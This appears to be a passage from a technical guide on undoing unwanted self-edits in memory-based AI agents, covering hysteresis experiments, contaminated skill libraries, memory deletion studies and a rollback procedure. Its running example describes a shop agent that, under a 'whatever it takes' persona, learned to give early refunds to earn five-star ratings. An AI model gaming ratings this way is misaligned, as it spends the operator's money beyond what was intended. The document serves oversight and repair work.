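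Even then, two answers to the same request may differ, because a model's outputs are partly random. At the temperature 0 setting, the model always picks the most likely token, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models' outputs still vary. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the main cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order of the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab fixed this and got identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, but the server handled about 61% less text in the same time. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%. Most operators have no such guarantee, and Microsoft's *reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even when the random seed and the fingerprint match.

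This noise matters most for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent used to refuse a request almost every time, a few runs will show whether it does so again, but a borderline request needs many more runs.

The operator can also check the input, which takes less work than testing behaviour. During a safety test, the operator saves the complete context that the scaffold builds for a few test requests. After a rollback, the scaffold builds those contexts again and a program compares them with the saved copies. Any difference other than a date points to something the operator forgot to restore.

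### Restoring the file and keeping the memories

Tallam tested what happens when an operator restores only the self-description file. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and its original file contained instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. The agent then received repeated messages from users who wanted fast, confident answers, and it chose which messages to store as memories. Finally, Tallam restored the original file but kept the memories.

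In each condition, the agent advised on five workplace decisions with missing information, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with the current file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful file, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive file, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Decisive file, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
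| Careful file restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Hysteresis is behavioural change that remains after someone has reversed the edit. Tallam measures it as a share of the original change:

H = (score after restoring − original score) / (score after the edit − original score)

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

A value of 0 would mean the old behaviour had fully returned, and a value of 1 would mean restoring the file had no effect. So about two thirds of the shift towards a decisive style remained. The figure depends on the measure, and the same calculation for thoroughness gives (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8) = 0.94.

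It is less clear whether the edited file caused the change that remained. One of the messages asked the agent to keep in mind that this team prefers a fast first answer to a complete one, which gives an agent with the careful file a reason to answer quickly too. It might have stored the same request, and scored 5.4, even if nobody had edited the file. Testing this would require a fifth condition, in which the agent receives the same messages under the careful file. The experiment does show that the memories kept affecting the agent's behavior after the file was restored, so an operator who checked only the file would have missed the change.

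One study by a single author can't support much more than that. It used one small model and five tasks, and the judge saw the current self-description beside each answer, so it was not blind to the edit. The averages seem to come from five answers each. If so, a one-point change in one answer's score would move the 0.68 by 0.04. Tallam calls the result preliminary. The formula for π_θ already implies that partial restoration can fail, because the memories are part of s_t. The 0.68 describes only this set-up and shouldn't be used to predict how another agent will behave.

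### The follow-up pilot

Tallam then ran a pilot on two other models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Running each model on ten tasks with three random seeds under the same four conditions gave 240 answers. A program, rather than a judge, measured how far each answer was from the control answer (careful file, no memories), both by the share of characters that differed and by meaning, using embeddings. Hysteresis was the distance after restoring the file divided by the distance with the edited file and memories.

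Hysteresis averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when measured by meaning, and 0.92 and 0.95 when measured by characters. All four averages were well above the 0.30 threshold Tallam had set two days before the run.

These ratios are higher than 0.68 but are weaker evidence of a lasting change. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance in meaning from the control answer was 0.153 with the edited file alone and 0.149 with the careful file restored and the memories kept. In the second case, the prompt differed from the control only by the added memories, which moved the answers about as far as the edit had. Other text of the same length might have moved them as far.

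Tallam acknowledges three weaknesses that make the result hard to interpret:

- The memory was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, prepared in advance. The agents did not write it, so it could not contain anything they had learned under the edited file.
- Answer length affects the character measure. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 after the file was restored, possibly because the 50 memory items were themselves short.
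- No condition restored the file and also cleared the memory.

The control answers were also compared only with themselves, which sets their distance at zero. Two runs of an unedited agent would normally differ a little, but the pilot did not measure this difference. Tallam planned a larger study of 2,700 answers that adds the missing condition, in which the memory is cleared. Clearing the memory should reproduce the control, so another planned condition, which uses neutral text of the same length as the memories, is more useful.

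### A score for how hard each layer is to govern

*Layered Mutability* divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, later alignment training, self-description, memory, and changes to the weights during use. Each layer gets a "governance load", a score for how much trouble it is likely to cause whoever oversees the agent:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 prevents division by zero. With Tallam's inputs, the scores for memory and self-description are:

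```
Memory:            0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05)
                   = 0.364 / 0.60 = 0.61

Self-description:  1.00 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.95) / (1.00 + 0.05)
                   = 0.025 / 1.05 = 0.02
```

Memory scores about 25 times higher than the self-description, even though the self-description changes more often, because the self-description is a file, which Tallam rates as easy to read and restore. Tallam says the inputs are illustrative guesses, so the ratio isn't a measurement. The formula is more useful for finding out which guess matters. If an operator keeps good snapshots and raises the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.95, memory's score falls from 0.61 to 0.05. The self-description's reversibility rating of 0.95 also looks high for an agent with memories, since restoring the file in Tallam's experiment removed only about a third of the change.

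### Why deleting the bad entry is not enough

Restoring an old snapshot also discards everything useful the agent has learned since, so an operator may prefer to delete only the bad entries. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tested this on an agent that saved every skill it distilled from its work. Its success rate on 50 command-line tasks rose to 62.3% in the third round, then fell to 50.0% in the fifth, when it had 179 skills. Removing the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost.

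The agent had the bad skills in its context when it wrote later ones, which repeated their mistakes. For example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git led to two more faulty skills, for merging and rebasing code, which stayed in the library after the first one was removed. When the researchers removed the eight skills and all their descendants, they recovered 6.7 points. Operators usually can't do this, because skill libraries don't record which skills were in the context when the agent wrote a new one.

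Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is a fair description of deletion, but they did not test a full restoration. The agent's model was frozen, so reloading the 105 skills from the third round should restore that round's success rate, apart from noise. The study also measured ability rather than values. Its margins of error are wide, so the split between 1.7 and 6.7 points is rough.

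Agents also derive new records from facts and preferences. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system turned 2,795 conversation turns into 967 memories. Deleting a message doesn't delete paraphrases of it, and the deleted text can survive in index files and backups. One version of the memory program mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting a source, correcting it or making it out of date. Afterwards, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent. The paper's own method follows recorded links from each source to everything derived from it. When the links were complete, no affected item stayed available, but when 1% of them were missing, 17.7% of affected items did, because one missing link can hide everything derived further down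 the chain.

Reversing an edit to a setting can fail simply because the earlier state wasn't recorded. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new file contains only the 60. It doesn't show whether the limit was 30 before or wasn't set at all. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model propose changes to an agent's program in 600 tasks, along with instructions for undoing each change. For 197 of the 478 changes that worked, the undo instructions failed a test of whether they restored the earlier state. Taking a snapshot before each edit avoids the problem because nobody has to work out how to reverse the edit.

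### What to record

To find an entry's descendants, the scaffold has to record more than the text and date of each entry. For each derived memory, *MemShift* (2026) recommends storing the versions of its sources, the version of the definition it relied on, and who or what wrote it. Three portable memory formats it examined record sources but not definition versions. For a self-editing agent, the equivalent of the definition version is the version of the instructions in force when the entry was written.

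Suppose the kitchenware agent now retrieves only the notes that match each task. Version 7 of its persona file contained the line "Keep every customer happy, whatever it takes", and staff removed the line in version 8. The log might look like this:

```
Entry  Date      Content                        Persona  Notes in context
N14    2 March   Carrier tracking runs about    v6       none
                 a day behind.
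N17    9 March   Upset customers leave five     v7       N14
                 stars after an early refund.
S05    16 March  Script: refund-order           v8       N17
N22    18 March  The courier is closed on       v8       none
                 Sundays.
```

The agent wrote N17 under the bad persona. It wrote the refund script after staff had corrected the persona, but N17 was still in its context, so the script is suspect too. N14 and N22 can stay. A search by date would have either missed the script or also removed N22.

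*MemShift* points out that a list of what the agent read only approximates what an entry depends on, so the log can only show which entries a bad one may have affected. N17, for example, may have had no effect on the script. If an agent loads its whole notes file every session, a bad entry may have affected every entry written after it. The operator of such an agent might as well restore an old snapshot and check each later entry before adding it back.

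### The rollback procedure

1. Stop the agent from acting and writing, and copy its whole current state. The copy is evidence of what went wrong, and some tools destroy that evidence. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, present a system that saves the whole memory at every write, but it deletes all later versions when it restores an earlier one.
2. Choose the last snapshot that passed the safety tests before the bad edit, and select it by its version number. ChronoMem also accepts requests in ordinary language, but on one benchmark it picked the right version only 20.5% of the time.
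3. Restore everything in the inventory from that snapshot, rebuild the search indexes and start a new session.
4. Use the log to sort the entries written since the snapshot. Leave out the bad edit and everything derived from it. Put the rest through the acceptance test as if they were new.
5. Compare the saved contexts, then rerun the safety tests and compare the results with those from the date of the snapshot.
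6. Search for the removed content in summaries, caches and the agent's answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this separately from success at the task, because an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still influences its answer.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is no substitute for restoring an earlier state. Su and colleagues compared the two on three small open models, using questions about long conversations. The models scored below 3% when told to answer as if the later events had not happened, and 31% to 39% when the earlier state was actually restored.

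If the agent can't stay offline while someone sorts through months of entries, the operator can remove the suspect ones first and repair them later. Zhao and colleagues withdraw every affected item at once, rebuild what they can from sources that are still valid, and restore only those that pass a check. In one of their benchmarks, this recovered 22% of the repairable items after a deletion and 45% after a correction. The agent loses some useful skills for a while, but it doesn't act on the bad ones during the repair.

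An operator should practise undoing edits on a copy of the agent before needing to do it for real. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

### What rollback cannot reach

Restoring the kitchenware agent's files does not recover the money it has refunded. Neither ChronoMem nor the session rewind in Google's agent software reverses effects outside the agent. Ding and colleagues propose linking every action to the records that justified it. The shop could then list every refund the agent made with N17 in its context and decide what to do about each.

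Other agents may have copied the text, even if they run on different models, because a skill is ordinary writing that any model can follow. When Shang and colleagues gave a filtered version of their skill library to four other models, all four improved by 8 to 16 points. A harmful skill would presumably transfer as easily. The operator has to know which agents share a memory or library, and search those too.

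If someone has used the agent's logs to train a model, the bad edit may have affected that model's weights. Zhao and colleagues tested a case like this with a small set of trained weights that served as a skill. Without any repair, the skill suppressed 8.7% of the material it was supposed to forget. Cleaning the memory store raised this only to 12.5%, while also repairing the weights raised it to 86.4%. Logs from a period under investigation should therefore stay out of training data until the investigation ends.

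A provider may also have replaced the model since the snapshot was taken. The old notes then go to a model with different weights, so the safety results from the date of the snapshot no longer apply. An operator who learns of a replacement in advance can run the same tests on both models while the old one is still available. Once the old model is gone, the operator can only test the restored state on the new model as if it were a new agent.

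Old snapshots can contain personal data that the shop has since deleted at a customer's request. Restoring one would bring the data back, so the operator has to repeat those deletions after every rollback. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes, some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records, so a rollback can't restore everything.

The conditions that led to the bad edit may still be there after the shop undoes it. If customers still give five stars for early refunds, and the agent still learns from ratings, it will probably write the same note again within weeks. Some customers will also have learned that complaining gets them a refund. Before the shop lets the agent write again, it should change the feedback or add a check that blocks that kind of note.
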